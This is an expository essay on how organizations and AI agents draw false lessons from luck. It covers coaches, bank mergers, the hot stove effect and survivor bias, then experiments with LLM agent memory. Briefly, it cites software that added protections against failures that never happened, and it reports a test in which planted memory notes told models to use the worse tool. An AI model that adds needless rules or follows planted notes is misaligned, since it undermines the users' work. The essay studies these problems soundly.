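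The economists also measured one kind of luck directly, the share of free throws that a team's opponents make. A free throw is an unopposed shot, and a coach has almost no influence on how many the other team makes. Betting markets cannot predict the share. Yet when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters for the next game. The effect is small, but there would be none if coaches ignored luck. According to BYU, the economists estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

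An earlier version of the study, on American football (Lefgren and colleagues, 2011), describes the error as a small change to Bayes' rule. In its model, a coach starts with some odds that his plan is the right one and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio for the final margin. That ratio already uses all the information in the score. A biased coach then multiplies the odds again by some factor after a win, or divides them by it after a loss, and so counts part of the evidence twice. Suppose a coach thinks his plan has a 50% chance of being right, and a one-point win or loss should leave that unchanged. If his factor is 1.5, he will put the chance at 60% after the narrow win and 40% after the narrow loss, so he keeps the plan after the win and drops it after the loss. Some agent-memory systems build in a similar jump between success and failure by using separate instructions for writing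 up each.

The football data, from 5,661 games, fit the model. Teams' balance between passing and running was more than twice as persistent after a win as after a loss. Coaches reacted as strongly to expected wins as to surprising ones, and they changed their offense in response to how well their defense had played.

Meier, Flepp and Franck, in *Replication*, found the same jump in the NBA. According to van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, they also found outcome bias in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. Van Ours studied the 264 mid-season changes of manager in Europe's five main football leagues between 2017 and 2025. He compared the points each team had won with the points it deserved, based on the quality of the chances it created and allowed. In all five leagues, winning few points in the last three matches made a change of manager more likely.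 The quality of play in those matches had a clear separate effect only in Germany.

After the change of manager, teams that had recently won no more points than their play deserved improved by 0.24 to 0.42 points a match. Van Ours attributes the gain to regression to the mean, in which unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones because the bad luck behind them seldom continues. A board would naturally credit the new manager instead. From the change to the end of the season, the clubs won about as many points as bookmakers expected. That comparison is not conclusive, since bookmakers would also expect more of a team with a better manager. But most of the earlier studies he reviews also found that changing the manager mid-season had no average effect on performance.

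### Near misses that count as successes

Coaches respond too little to near misses such as one-point wins. They tend to keep their line-up even after barely winning a game they had expected to win easily.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. They argue that managers count such events as successes and therefore feel safer, although the calculated risk has not fallen. People can know the correct odds and still act on how safe they feel. To test the effect of near misses, they gave two groups the same record of failures, but gave only one group an added paragraph about near misses.

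The fruit ship from the earlier example shows how the error enters an organization's records. Suppose the captain sails ten times when the forecast gives a 30% chance of a storm, and on three of those voyages a storm crosses his route a few hours after the ship has passed. A company that counts arrivals records ten successes in ten and may decide that the forecasts are too pessimistic. If it counted storms instead, it would find three in ten, which matches the forecast.

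### When nobody knows whether it worked

Managers may never find out whether a merger succeeded, whereas in basketball everyone at least agrees on who won. A bank that absorbs another soon has no separate accounts for it, and dozens of other decisions also affect the combined business.

Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, argues that this outcome ambiguity can produce superstitious learning even before anyone makes a mistake about causes. Managers who cannot tell how their past deals turned out judge their skill by the number of deals they have made. Each purchase then makes them more confident, whether or not they have learned anything. Zollo calls this a confidence trap, in which confidence grows earlier or faster than competence, his term for understanding which actions lead to which results.

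Zollo gives the example of Banc One, an American bank with long experience of moving the banks it bought onto its own computer systems. When it bought a Colorado bank that was already changing systems, it tried to complete that change and its own conversion at the same time, and a long period of instability followed. Zollo's opposite example is the chip maker Intel. Its managers were unsure what gave their factories such high yields, so they built new ones as exact copies, down to the colour of the walls.

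### The study of bank mergers

To test the idea, Zollo surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies in the United States in 1996. Of these, 164 had made an acquisition since 1985 and had not been bought themselves, and 51 replied. His analysis covers 167 acquisitions that 29 of them made between 1986 and 1995. He left out banks with fewer than five acquisitions because he also wanted to measure how varied each bank's experience was.

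One senior manager at each bank rated all its acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo measured perceived past success as the share of a bank's earlier deals given one of the top two ratings, which averaged 48%. He measured actual performance as the return on the buyer's shares over the 36 months after each deal, minus the return on companies of similar size and market-to-book ratio. The average buyer trailed those companies by 13 percentage points.

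The managers' ratings were almost unrelated to the share returns that followed the same deals, with a correlation of 0.06. The better a bank thought its earlier acquisitions had gone, the worse its shares did after the next one. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived past success, roughly from 48% of deals to 86%, went with a three-year return about 21 percentage points lower.

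In his fullest model, Zollo let this relation vary with three features of the bank. Experience was the number of earlier acquisitions. Written knowledge was the number of tools the bank had developed for handling them, such as checklists, integration manuals and staffing models. Variety was how much the banks it had bought differed in profitability before the purchase. With each feature measured in standard deviations above the average, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived past success changed the return, in percentage points, by

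−14 − 18 × experience + 19 × written knowledge + 14 × variety

In the table, "high" means one standard deviation above the average, and every feature not named is average.

| Type of bank | Change in three-year return, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average in all three | −14 |
| High experience | −32 |
| High written knowledge | +5 |
| High variety | 0 |
| High experience and high written knowledge | −13 |

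The negative effect of thinking well of past deals more than doubled at highly experienced banks. Zollo concludes that banks with high written knowledge avoided this effect, but by his coefficients, that holds only for banks with about average experience. A highly experienced bank would need written knowledge about 1.7 standard deviations above average to offset the effect fully.

Zollo plausibly argues that writing a manual or a post-mortem report (similar to a military after-action review) helped because managers had to compare what each of them saw and state how their actions led to the results. Varied deals also make it harder to assume that what the bank did last time will suit the next target. However, the data cannot rule out that well-run banks both wrote more manuals and made better purchases.

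The final article, Zollo's *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (2009), reports the same pattern. Companies that saw their past mergers as more successful tended to do worse in the next one. This relation strengthens with experience but weakens with written knowledge and varied experience. The working paper starts from the gap between confidence and competence, while the article's abstract drops the term "confidence trap" and stresses rare decisions whose results are hard to assess objectively. Todesco's summary for Bocconi University, *And Now, Marchionne, Don't Yield to Superstition*, adds that the problem was more severe in large companies. The working paper had found lower returns at larger buyers but reported no test of whether size worsened the effect of perceived past success.

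### Does experience help or hurt?

In *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*, Haleblian and Finkelstein found a U-shaped relation between buyers' experience and the performance of 449 acquisitions. Performance fell as buyers gained their first experience and rose again as they gained more. They attribute this to new buyers applying the lessons of their first purchase to targets that don't resemble it, while experienced buyers learn to tell deals apart. Acquisitions also did better the more the target resembled the buyer's earlier ones, which fits the idea that misapplied lessons cause the damage.

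This seems to conflict with Zollo's finding that experienced banks suffered most from believing they had been successful. But his model suggests that long experience may hurt buyers who are pleased with their record and help those who doubt it. An extra standard deviation of experience went with a return 25 points higher at banks whose perceived past success was one standard deviation below average, and 11 points lower at banks where it was one standard deviation above average.

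Bankers sometimes discount good results. Kim, Finkelstein and Haleblian (2015), in *All Aspirations Are Not Created Equal*, studied acquisitions by US commercial banks from 1988 to 2005. They argue that when a bank's past results have varied widely, its managers have trouble telling skill from luck. At such banks, how far results exceeded the target rightly had less influence on whether the bank made another acquisition. How far results fell short of the target had more influence, even though an erratic record makes a bad result just as hard to interpret as a good one.

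### Other explanations for the merger results

Zollo never measured confidence. He inferred it from a negative correlation, and that correlation could have other causes.

Regression to the mean, which he considers, is a weaker alternative explanation than he allows. It brings a bank with an outstanding record back toward the average, not below it. If every acquisition were a coin toss, a bank with ten past successes would be as likely to succeed on its next deal as a bank with ten failures, and the correlation between past success and later performance would be zero.

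A more serious possibility is that banks unhappy with their past deals looked harder for improvements, and so did better on their next acquisitions. The satisfied banks would then look worse by comparison even if they weren't overconfident. Zollo replies that the link between satisfaction and poorer results grew stronger with experience, which he takes as a sign of growing confidence. But a bank with twenty disappointing deals has more to study than a bank with five, so the search for improvements could also explain why the link grew stronger.

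Another problem is that the managers gave their ratings in 1996, when they already knew how later acquisitions had gone. After a painful recent merger, they may have remembered earlier ones as better than they had seemed at the time. That would produce a negative correlation even if nobody had been overconfident when the bank made the deal.

Share returns are also an imperfect measure of a merger's success. Investors may already have bid up the shares of a bank known for good acquisitions, leaving less room for later gains, and Zollo's comparison with similarly valued companies removes only part of this effect. The return also reflects everything else the bank did in those three years. The near-zero correlation between managers' ratings and returns might therefore be due either to the managers' poor judgment or to the weakness of share price as a measure of a single merger. However, random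 error in the returns would weaken their relation with past success but would not by itself make it negative.

Finally, only 29 banks made the 167 acquisitions, so the deals are not independent observations. Deals by the same bank share its managers and manuals, and those within three years of each other also share part of the same stock return. Ordinary significance tests therefore make the results look more certain than they are. Zollo reports that adding separate terms for the most active buyers did not change the results substantially. He left those terms out of his main analysis because they would also absorb real differences between banks in experience and written knowledge.

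The study is good evidence that a bank's satisfaction with its past acquisitions was no sign that the next would go well, but weaker evidence that overconfidence was the reason. Researchers could distinguish overconfidence from other explanations if managers wrote down, before each merger, how likely they thought it was to succeed.

### Learning from failure

If disappointed banks did improve because they searched harder, they were learning something from failure that they weren't learning from success. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's 2010 study, *Failing to Learn?*, found that organizations that launch rockets into orbit learned more effectively from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failures lost its value more slowly. Zollo cites a similar result for acquisitions. In a 2002 study, Mathew Hayward found that companies whose earlier deals had brought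 small losses did better on the next one than companies whose earlier deals had brought gains.

Rocket launches are unusually well suited to learning from failure. People can usually agree that a rocket was lost, and engineers can look for the cause using flight measurements and their detailed knowledge of the design. When most launches succeed, a failure is also strong evidence, as it was for the safety valve. A comparison of this kind still has to allow for organizations that gave up after failing, because the later data include only those that carried on and may make failure look more instructive than it was.

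Basketball coaches also made changes after losing, and lost more games as a result. A narrow loss gave them a strong motive to look for a cause, even though there was often no cause beyond a few lucky shots. Organizations learn more from failure than from success when people can trace what went wrong, but otherwise failure mostly leads them to abandon methods that were working.

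## Why false lessons escape correction

An organization that abandons a method too early gets no more results from it, so nothing corrects its low opinion of the method. A basketball coach who drops a good line-up after an unlucky loss, for example, doesn't find out how it would have done in the next game. An organization that adopts a method too readily is better placed to discover its mistake, because it keeps using the method and will eventually see it fail. But if it seldom uses the method, or the method seldom fails, the discovery can take decades.

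### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but it won't sit on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) used this image to name a general bias in learning, the hot stove effect. People and organizations repeat what has succeeded, so they neglect options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones.

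Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, derives the effect for several ways of learning. In one of them, the learner moves its belief part of the way toward each new result:

new belief = (1 − b) × old belief + b × latest result

Here b is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the latest result. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the belief is an estimate of the success rate.

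Suppose that many army units start out raiding through the front gate, which succeeds 80% of the time, and that all of them know this rate. They also know from long experience that the back gate works 60% of the time, and single results there no longer change their view. Each unit uses whichever gate it thinks is better. If b is 0.5, a failure halves a unit's estimate of the front gate's success rate. A failure on the first raid cuts the estimate from 80% to 40%, and even an estimate of 100% would fall to 50%, which is still below the back gate's 60%. Every unit therefore switches to the back gate the first time the front gate fails, which happens to 20% of units after one raid and to 49% within three (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). These units don't learn that the front gate was better, because they never use it again.

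Units that learn more slowly make this mistake less often. With b at 0.1, the belief falls below 60% only after three failures in a row, so only 0.8% of units abandon the front gate within three raids. Denrell and March find that slow learning, imprecise learning and unreliable memory reduce the bias but also make people more likely to persist with options that really are poor. If the enemy fortified the front gate so that every raid there failed, fast learners would abandon it after one failed raid, while slow learners might need three.

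Units would make the same mistake even if they gave all their results equal weight. If each unit kept an exact tally but stopped using the front gate after its first failure there, its recorded success rate would be 0% if it failed on the first raid, 50% if it failed on the second and 67% if it failed on the third. The average of all the units' final rates would be about 60%, although the true rate is 80%. Headquarters would get the right answer if it added up the raids of all the units, because a unit has on average four successes before its one failure. The units with the worst records made the fewest raids, so they count for little in the total.

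An organization doesn't have to give up an option completely for this to happen. Denrell gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but still hires a few from another. In his numerical illustration, a learner sees two results from an option whose true average is zero, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two results average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17, because the ten new results dilute the good luck. If they average −1, the expected final average is −2/3, because a single new result does little to dilute the bad luck. About 59% of such learners end up underestimating the option. The bias grows with the variability of the results and disappears only as the samples become large.

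Better reasoning does not always remove the bias toward low estimates. Denrell shows that ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their samples, are right on average. But in the standard case, where both the results and the learners' prior beliefs follow a normal distribution, most of them end up with estimates below that average, and a minority with high estimates makes up the difference. The bias reverses if learners investigate more after bad results than after good ones. An organization that investigates every failure and no successes will correct opinions that are too low and keep those that are too high.

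According to Denrell, experiments on individuals support the hot stove effect well, and there is field evidence that it can explain how much risk executives take. It can also affect groups, and Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "Collective Hot Stove Effect" in shared valuations. Online reviews are a natural example because few people buy a product with poor reviews, so few can correct them.

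### How long a lucky success can mislead

If a method that works 60% of the time happens to succeed on its first use, an organization may adopt it as reliable. Each later use has a 40% chance of failing, so the first failure takes 2.5 further uses on average (1/0.4). A team that uses the method every day will usually see it fail within days, but a unit that uses it in one operation a year will wait two and a half years on average, and the officers who adopted it may have moved on by then.

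| Chance of failure at each use | Average number of uses to the first failure | If used daily | If used yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 days | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 10 | 10 days | 10 years |
| 1% | 100 | about 3 months | 100 years |

These waits are the minimum, because one failure proves little when even a method that works 80% of the time sometimes fails. The organization would need about 30 uses on average before its record favoured a success rate of 60% over one of 80% by 20 to 1. That takes a month for a daily task and a whole career for a yearly one. Where the result is ambiguous, as it was for the managers who could not tell how their mergers had turned out, even a long record may not expose a false lesson.

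Methods that fail rarely but disastrously, such as once in 100 uses, are the most dangerous. Such a method has a 37% chance of getting through its first 100 uses without a failure. If 1,000 crews each used it 20 times, about 820 would see no failure and could easily conclude that it was safe. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) makes the same point about nuclear power. Major accidents are so rare that most people who work in nuclear safety will come to overestimate their ability to prevent them. Major discoveries are also rare, so most scientists will come to underestimate their chances of making one.

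Confidence can also affect how people interpret the evidence they receive. Levinthal and March write that confident people begin learning from the results they expect before they see any, and reinterpret disappointing results as better than they were. A unit that is sure of its method may therefore blame its first failure on bad luck. That explanation may even be correct, which makes the habit hard to break.

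### Competency traps and the myopia of learning

People get better at what they do often, so an organization can become so good at an inferior method that a better one looks worse whenever anyone tries it. This is called a competency trap, and it can keep the organization from switching even when it interprets every result correctly.

For example, an old method might succeed 70% of the time. A new one succeeds only 50% of the time at first, but gains four percentage points with each use until it reaches 90%. A manager who tries it three times should expect a success rate of about 54% and will probably go back to the old method. The new method catches up on its sixth use and has made up for its early losses by the eleventh. From then on, its success rate is 20 points higher. A warehouse that used it daily would make up the early losses in less than two weeks, but a navy that could practise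 it only in a yearly exercise would need eleven years, and few admirals stay in one post that long.

Levinthal and March cite the Ford Motor Company, which became extremely efficient at making the Model T. When it had to change to the Model A, it closed the factory for a long time.

"The Myopia of Learning" treats the competency trap as part of a broader shortsightedness. Organizations learn most readily from immediate, local results, so they tend to overlook the long run and the larger system they belong to. They also overlook failures. People fail less often as they settle into work they do well, and they expect to keep succeeding if they then move into unfamiliar work.

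Skilled staff can also prolong a bad policy by making it work. Levinthal and March give the example of an arms manufacturer whose managers respond to a shrinking US military budget by finding customers abroad. The new sales help the firm but reduce the pressure on managers to ask whether it is in the right business. Similarly, a unit with a poor doctrine and very good sergeants may go years without a failure that anyone blames on the doctrine.

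Organizations can also fall into the opposite trap, which Levinthal and March call the failure trap. An organization tries something new, fails, and replaces it with something else that also fails. Levinthal and March argue that this can go on indefinitely because most new ideas are bad, even good ones work poorly until people have practised them, and organizations are slow to lower their targets. An organization in this trap may discard several methods that would have worked better than the old one, and each time the hot stove effect prevents it from finding out.

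*Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) shows that more foresight would not solve the problem, although the word "myopia" suggests it would. The paper models a learner that looks ahead and follows the best possible strategy for dividing its time between testing options and using the best one. Even this learner comes to prefer options that start well and get worse with practice over options of equal expected value that start badly and improve. The cause is again that underestimates are harder to correct than overestimates. Because the strategy is already the best available, giving every option that starts badly a longer trial would on average lose more than it gained. A well-run organization will therefore still reject some options that would have improved with practice. It can reserve some trials for rejected options, but it cannot test them all until it is sure without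 lowering its overall returns.

### Learning only from the survivors

An organization can make up for its limited experience by watching others, but it mostly sees those that survived. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, a 2003 article by Denrell, shows that this makes risky practices look good even when they don't affect average performance.

Imagine 100 cautious firms that each earn $10 million a year, and 100 bold firms that each stake everything on one product. Half of the bold firms earn $30 million, and the other half lose $10 million and close. Both groups average $10 million, so boldness has made no difference on average. A consultant who arrives a year later will find only the surviving firms, and if she studies the 50 most profitable, all of them will be bold. Boldness would look good even if it lowered average profit. If the successful bold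 firms earned $25 million and the others lost $15 million, the bold group would average only $5 million, but its survivors would still earn two and a half times as much as the cautious firms.

The consultant's arithmetic is correct, and visiting more of the surviving firms would only make her more confident. She needs the records of firms that no longer exist. Denrell argues that the same bias favours any practice that makes results less predictable, such as acting on little information or concentrating resources instead of spreading them. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) reports that when Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also studied failures, they said they hadn't, "because we're interested in success".

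Survivor sampling and the hot stove effect push beliefs about risk in opposite directions. In the hot stove effect, firms that try a risky practice often get a bad result early and drop it, so the practice looks worse to them than it is. In survivor sampling, managers who watch other companies see mainly those that took the risk and succeeded, so the practice looks better than it is. An organization can therefore be too cautious about risks it has tried and too optimistic about those it has only read about.

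### AI agents that commit too early

An AI agent that hands out work to other agents has to choose between the one with the best record so far and one it has hardly tried. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested how well language models make this choice. In each of 50 rounds, a model passed a simple arithmetic question to one of two simulated peers, A, which answered correctly 60% of the time, or B, which did so 50% of the time. The model was not given these rates, but before each choice it saw how often it had asked each peer and how often the answer had been right. Choi and colleagues ran the test 30 times on each of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.

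For comparison, they used a standard algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In each round, it picks the peer with the higher score:

score = success rate so far + √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of the round and n is how many times the algorithm has already asked that peer. The second term is a bonus that is larger for peers the algorithm has asked less often. Suppose that by round 20 one peer has been right 11 times out of 17 and the other once out of 3. Their scores are 0.65 + 0.42 = 1.07 and 0.33 + 1.00 = 1.33, so the algorithm asks the second peer despite its worse record. As the algorithm asks a peer more often, that peer's bonus shrinks and its success rate counts for more.

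UCB tried both peers and came to favour the better one. All three language models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, frequently the worse one, and stay with it, so in most runs peer A got either nearly all of the 50 questions or almost none. In versions of the test with other success rates, Qwen often gave nearly all its questions to a peer that was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models, but it also often committed too early.

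The hot stove effect explains how such a choice can become permanent. An agent that asked each peer once and then always chose the one with the better record would never return to peer A if A's first answer was wrong and peer B's was right, which happens in 20% of runs (0.4 × 0.5). A's record would stay at zero because the agent would never ask it again, while B's first correct answer would keep its record above zero.

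The test with rates of 60% and 50% is hard, however. Even an agent that gave each peer 25 questions would see the weaker peer finish ahead about one time in five. Choosing the wrong peer also does little harm, since it loses an average of only five correct answers over the 50 rounds. The pattern matters more for an organization whose agents choose between suppliers or plans that differ widely.

#### Whether better instructions helped

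The instructions in the main test warned the models that a peer with very few attempts might be "underexplored", but the models still committed early. The test had no version without the warning, so it cannot show whether the warning helped.

Choi and colleagues then tried stronger help, but only with Qwen and with peers that succeeded 60% and 40% of the time. They counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. With the ordinary instructions, 50% of runs locked in, no better than if the model had picked a peer at random at the start and kept it. Including the full UCB formula in the instructions reduced this to 23%. When a separate program calculated the scores and showed them to the model, no runs locked in. Qwen could use the scores correctly but not reliably calculate them. A newer model might well manage the calculation, and the experiment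 does not show whether GPT-5 would have needed the program.

In a larger test, GPT-5, Qwen and two other small models answered graduate-level science questions as a group. In each of three rounds per question, every model chose another model, read its answer and revised its own. GPT-5 chose Qwen in 294 of 297 rounds. Choi and colleagues present this as a failure to explore, but it may have been the right choice, because Qwen alone was more accurate than the other two small models. The group's accuracy is better evidence of a failure to explore. In the learning phase, final accuracy averaged 43% when the models chose which model to consult, 47% when the choice was random and 54% when an algorithm similar to UCB chose for them. In a second phase with new questions, accuracy was 46% with the models' own choices, 44% with random choices and 58% with the algorithm.

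The algorithm and the models both learned from records of which answers had been correct. An organization that waits years to learn whether a decision worked would benefit much less from such an algorithm. The benefit also depends on how much the models differ. When Choi and colleagues repeated the test with four stronger and more evenly matched models, the algorithm's lead over the models' own choices fell from about 11 percentage points to between two and four.

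## What AI agents learn from lucky and unlucky runs

The models in Choi and colleagues' test saw only a tally of each peer's right answers. Many agents save advice in words instead, so after every run a model has to decide what the result meant, and it can draw a false lesson from luck. In an experiment from October 2026, several models wrote harmful advice because of bad luck, but hardly any did so because of good luck. Other studies show that false notes can persist long after an agent saves them. When developers train a model's weights instead, they can make the same mistake themselves by crediting a reward for an improvement it didn't cause.

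### How a run becomes a saved lesson

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a memory system for agents that browse websites and repair software. It works in a loop:

1. Before a task, the software finds the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the record of the run and labels it a success or a failure, without an answer key.
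4. The label determines the writing instruction. After a success, the model explains why the run worked and what is worth repeating. After a failure, it explains what went wrong and how to prevent it.
5. The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short text. The software simply adds them to the store.

Agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.8% of a set of web tasks with a memory of lessons from earlier runs and 40.5% without it. Lessons from failures contributed to the gain. On the shopping tasks, agents succeeded 49.7% of the time when they stored lessons from both successes and failures, and 46.5% when they stored lessons only from successes.

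Labels are one source of error. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the labels on the shopping tasks with the true results, 72.7% were right, so more than a quarter of the runs were processed with the wrong writing instruction. They then simulated judges of different accuracy. The agents did best with true labels, but their success rate hardly changed between 70% and 90% accuracy. The system therefore tolerates wrong labels well, but this also makes the agents' improvement weak evidence that the individual lessons are true.

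A correct label can still lead to a false lesson. The failure instruction tells the model to "reflect and think why the trajectory failed", which implies that the agent did something wrong. If a sound decision failed by chance, the model still has to write something even though there is no mistake to find.

### An experiment with assigned luck

Nakayashiki tested what models write in that situation and whether it changes what they do next. The experiment used 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a log of 180 to 365 past runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

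Nakayashiki built every task so that no single further result could change which tool was better. In a sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs (84%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60%). Another failure would leave the better tool at 202 of 241, which is still 84%.

For each task, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of an earlier run. The agent used either the better or the worse tool, and the run either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. Because Nakayashiki assigned the results, they contained no hidden information about the decision. A model then wrote a lesson from each run, using slightly modified instructions from ReasoningBank.

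Next, a fresh session of the same model, the "reader", chose which tool to use first in the following run. It saw the full log, the previous run's tool and result, and one saved note. The note contained the lesson from that run, a lesson from a run with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact. Eleven models gave 90,084 usable answers, and Nakayashiki had published the plan and the analysis code before collecting them.

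After the better tool failed by chance, readers given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. The rate was 0.4% both for readers given an irrelevant note and for readers given a lesson written from a success. All of them had the same log and knew about the failure, so the report of the failure had almost no effect without the lesson.

The main measure also subtracts the rate at which readers chose the worse tool after a success of the better one, which was 0.1% with either note:

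(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95% interval is 9.7 to 12.6 points. The lesson had no such effect without a recent failure. When the same text followed a reported success of the better tool, readers chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

After the worse tool succeeded by luck, readers chose it again in 0.4% of runs when given the lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki therefore found false lessons only from bad luck.

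### How reasonable advice led to the wrong tool

Some of the harmful lessons contained sensible advice that the reader applied in the wrong situation. In one task, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should try the other one in the same run. The next agent to read this advice was starting a new run, but it cited the advice and began with a tool that had worked in 196 of 365 runs instead of one that had worked in 309.

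xAI's Grok 4.7 came closer to writing down a false belief. It called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check", and its reader also switched to the worse tool. In another task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", and its reader kept the better tool. These are single examples, and Nakayashiki did not count how often each kind of lesson occurred.

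The wording of the failure instruction may be part of the cause. Nakayashiki used a version that called for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which invites the model to recommend doing something differently. Nakayashiki also cites *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that proposes changes to an agent's setup. Under some conditions, including instructions that presupposed failures, the software added protections against failures that had never happened.

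### Differences between models

The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The average of 11.6% combines models that never made the error with one that made it in more than a third of cases. The third and fourth columns give the results for two changed writing instructions.

| Model | Lesson, standard instructions | Lesson, with a note on decision quality | Lesson, one instruction for both results | Irrelevant note |
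|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
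| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Each model read only the lessons it had written, so a low figure may mean that it wrote better lessons or that it was better at ignoring bad ones. Either way, an organization that changes the model behind its agents cannot assume that the same memory software will work as before.

Nakayashiki also gave the models a planted note that told them to use the worse tool without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never followed it in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 followed it four times. Yet both chose the worse tool in more than a tenth of cases after reading a lesson they had drawn from a chance failure. A company that tested these two models only with planted notes of this kind would have missed the problem.

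### How many of these choices were mistakes

Switching tools after a failure is sometimes right. In the half of the tasks where the record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, the lesson led agents to choose the worse tool only 4.2 points more often. In the other half, which had no such statement, the increase was 18.1 points.

Without the statement, a reader could suspect that the failed tool was still broken. For the tools with success rates of 84% and 60%, switching makes sense if the chance that the first is still broken is above about 28%, because 0.84 × (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.60. Nothing in the task suggested a chance that high. The prompt described both tools as operational, and readers with an irrelevant note hardly ever switched. Still, only the 4.2 points are clearly errors. The two halves also contained different tasks, so the comparison suggests but does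 not prove that adding the statement would help.

The error does little practical harm in this setting. With the same two tools, an agent that read each lesson only once would fail about one extra time in 230 runs (0.16 × 0.112 × 0.24 ≈ 0.0043). At Qwen's rate, it would fail about one extra time in 75. The harm could be much greater if the agent kept reading the lesson, or if a single failure were as expensive as a failed merger.

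### Why good luck had so little effect

Lucky successes may have done so little harm because the reader could see the log. A lesson that recommends the worse tool contradicts the log, and the reader can check the lesson against it. Advice to have a fallback ready after a failure doesn't contradict the log, so the reader has less reason to question it.

The script may also have contributed. The scripted agent justified choosing the better tool by saying it was more reliable, but gave no reason for choosing the worse one. So after a run with the worse tool, the model that wrote the lesson had no argument to praise or repeat.

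Most organizations have no log like this for their important decisions. An army unit that has raided through the back gate once, successfully, doesn't have 240 earlier raids through each gate to compare. An agent advising that unit would have only the lucky result and its own lesson about it. Nakayashiki did not test readers without the log, so the experiment cannot show that AI agents are safe from being misled by luck. Even with the log, DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed with the lucky tool in 8 of 256 tasks after reading the lesson, and in none after reading an irrelevant note.

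Nakayashiki cites an earlier study, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), which found that the most recent outcomes strongly influenced language models making repeated choices. The latest failure barely affected the readers with irrelevant notes, perhaps because their log contained hundreds of earlier results. These readers were also newer models, so the log may not be the whole explanation.

The effect of bad luck matches the first step of the hot stove effect. An agent with the full log could still return to the better tool, but one with only its notes might not, because it would collect no new results that contradicted them.

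### Two changes to the writing instructions

Nakayashiki tried two ways of preventing the false lessons. One was to add three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions, telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the result, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound on that basis. With this change, the average rate of choosing the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 7.5%.

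The other change replaced the separate instructions for success and failure with a single one and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. This reduced the rate to 3.1%. Because the experiment introduced both at once, it cannot show which one lowered the rate more.

Neither change worked for every model. Mistral Large 4 did about as badly with either change as it had with the standard instructions. Six models had shown a clear effect of bad luck. By the standard Nakayashiki set in advance, the added sentences reduced the harm for three of them, and the single instruction reduced it for five.

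Both changes may also have a drawback that the experiment could not detect. Every failure in it was temporary, so drawing no conclusion was always right. If a tool had stayed broken, an instruction that discourages conclusions from one result might have kept the agent using it. Developers would need to repeat the test with some lasting faults before relying on either change. Neither change has the agent check a lesson against further runs before saving it.

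The result has other limits. The readers named a tool but didn't run it, and each saw a single lesson once, while real agents accumulate many. Nakayashiki had no group whose note simply restated the failure as a fact, so some of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice rather than from the advice. The tasks were invented, so they can't show how often real agents face such choices, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

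### Noise in a series of runs

Each lesson an agent saves affects its later runs, which produce further lessons, so early luck can influence everything that follows. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* by running ReasoningBank and an older system, Agent Workflow Memory, several times on the same web tasks. Both used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents received the true result of each run, so wrong labels could not explain the findings.

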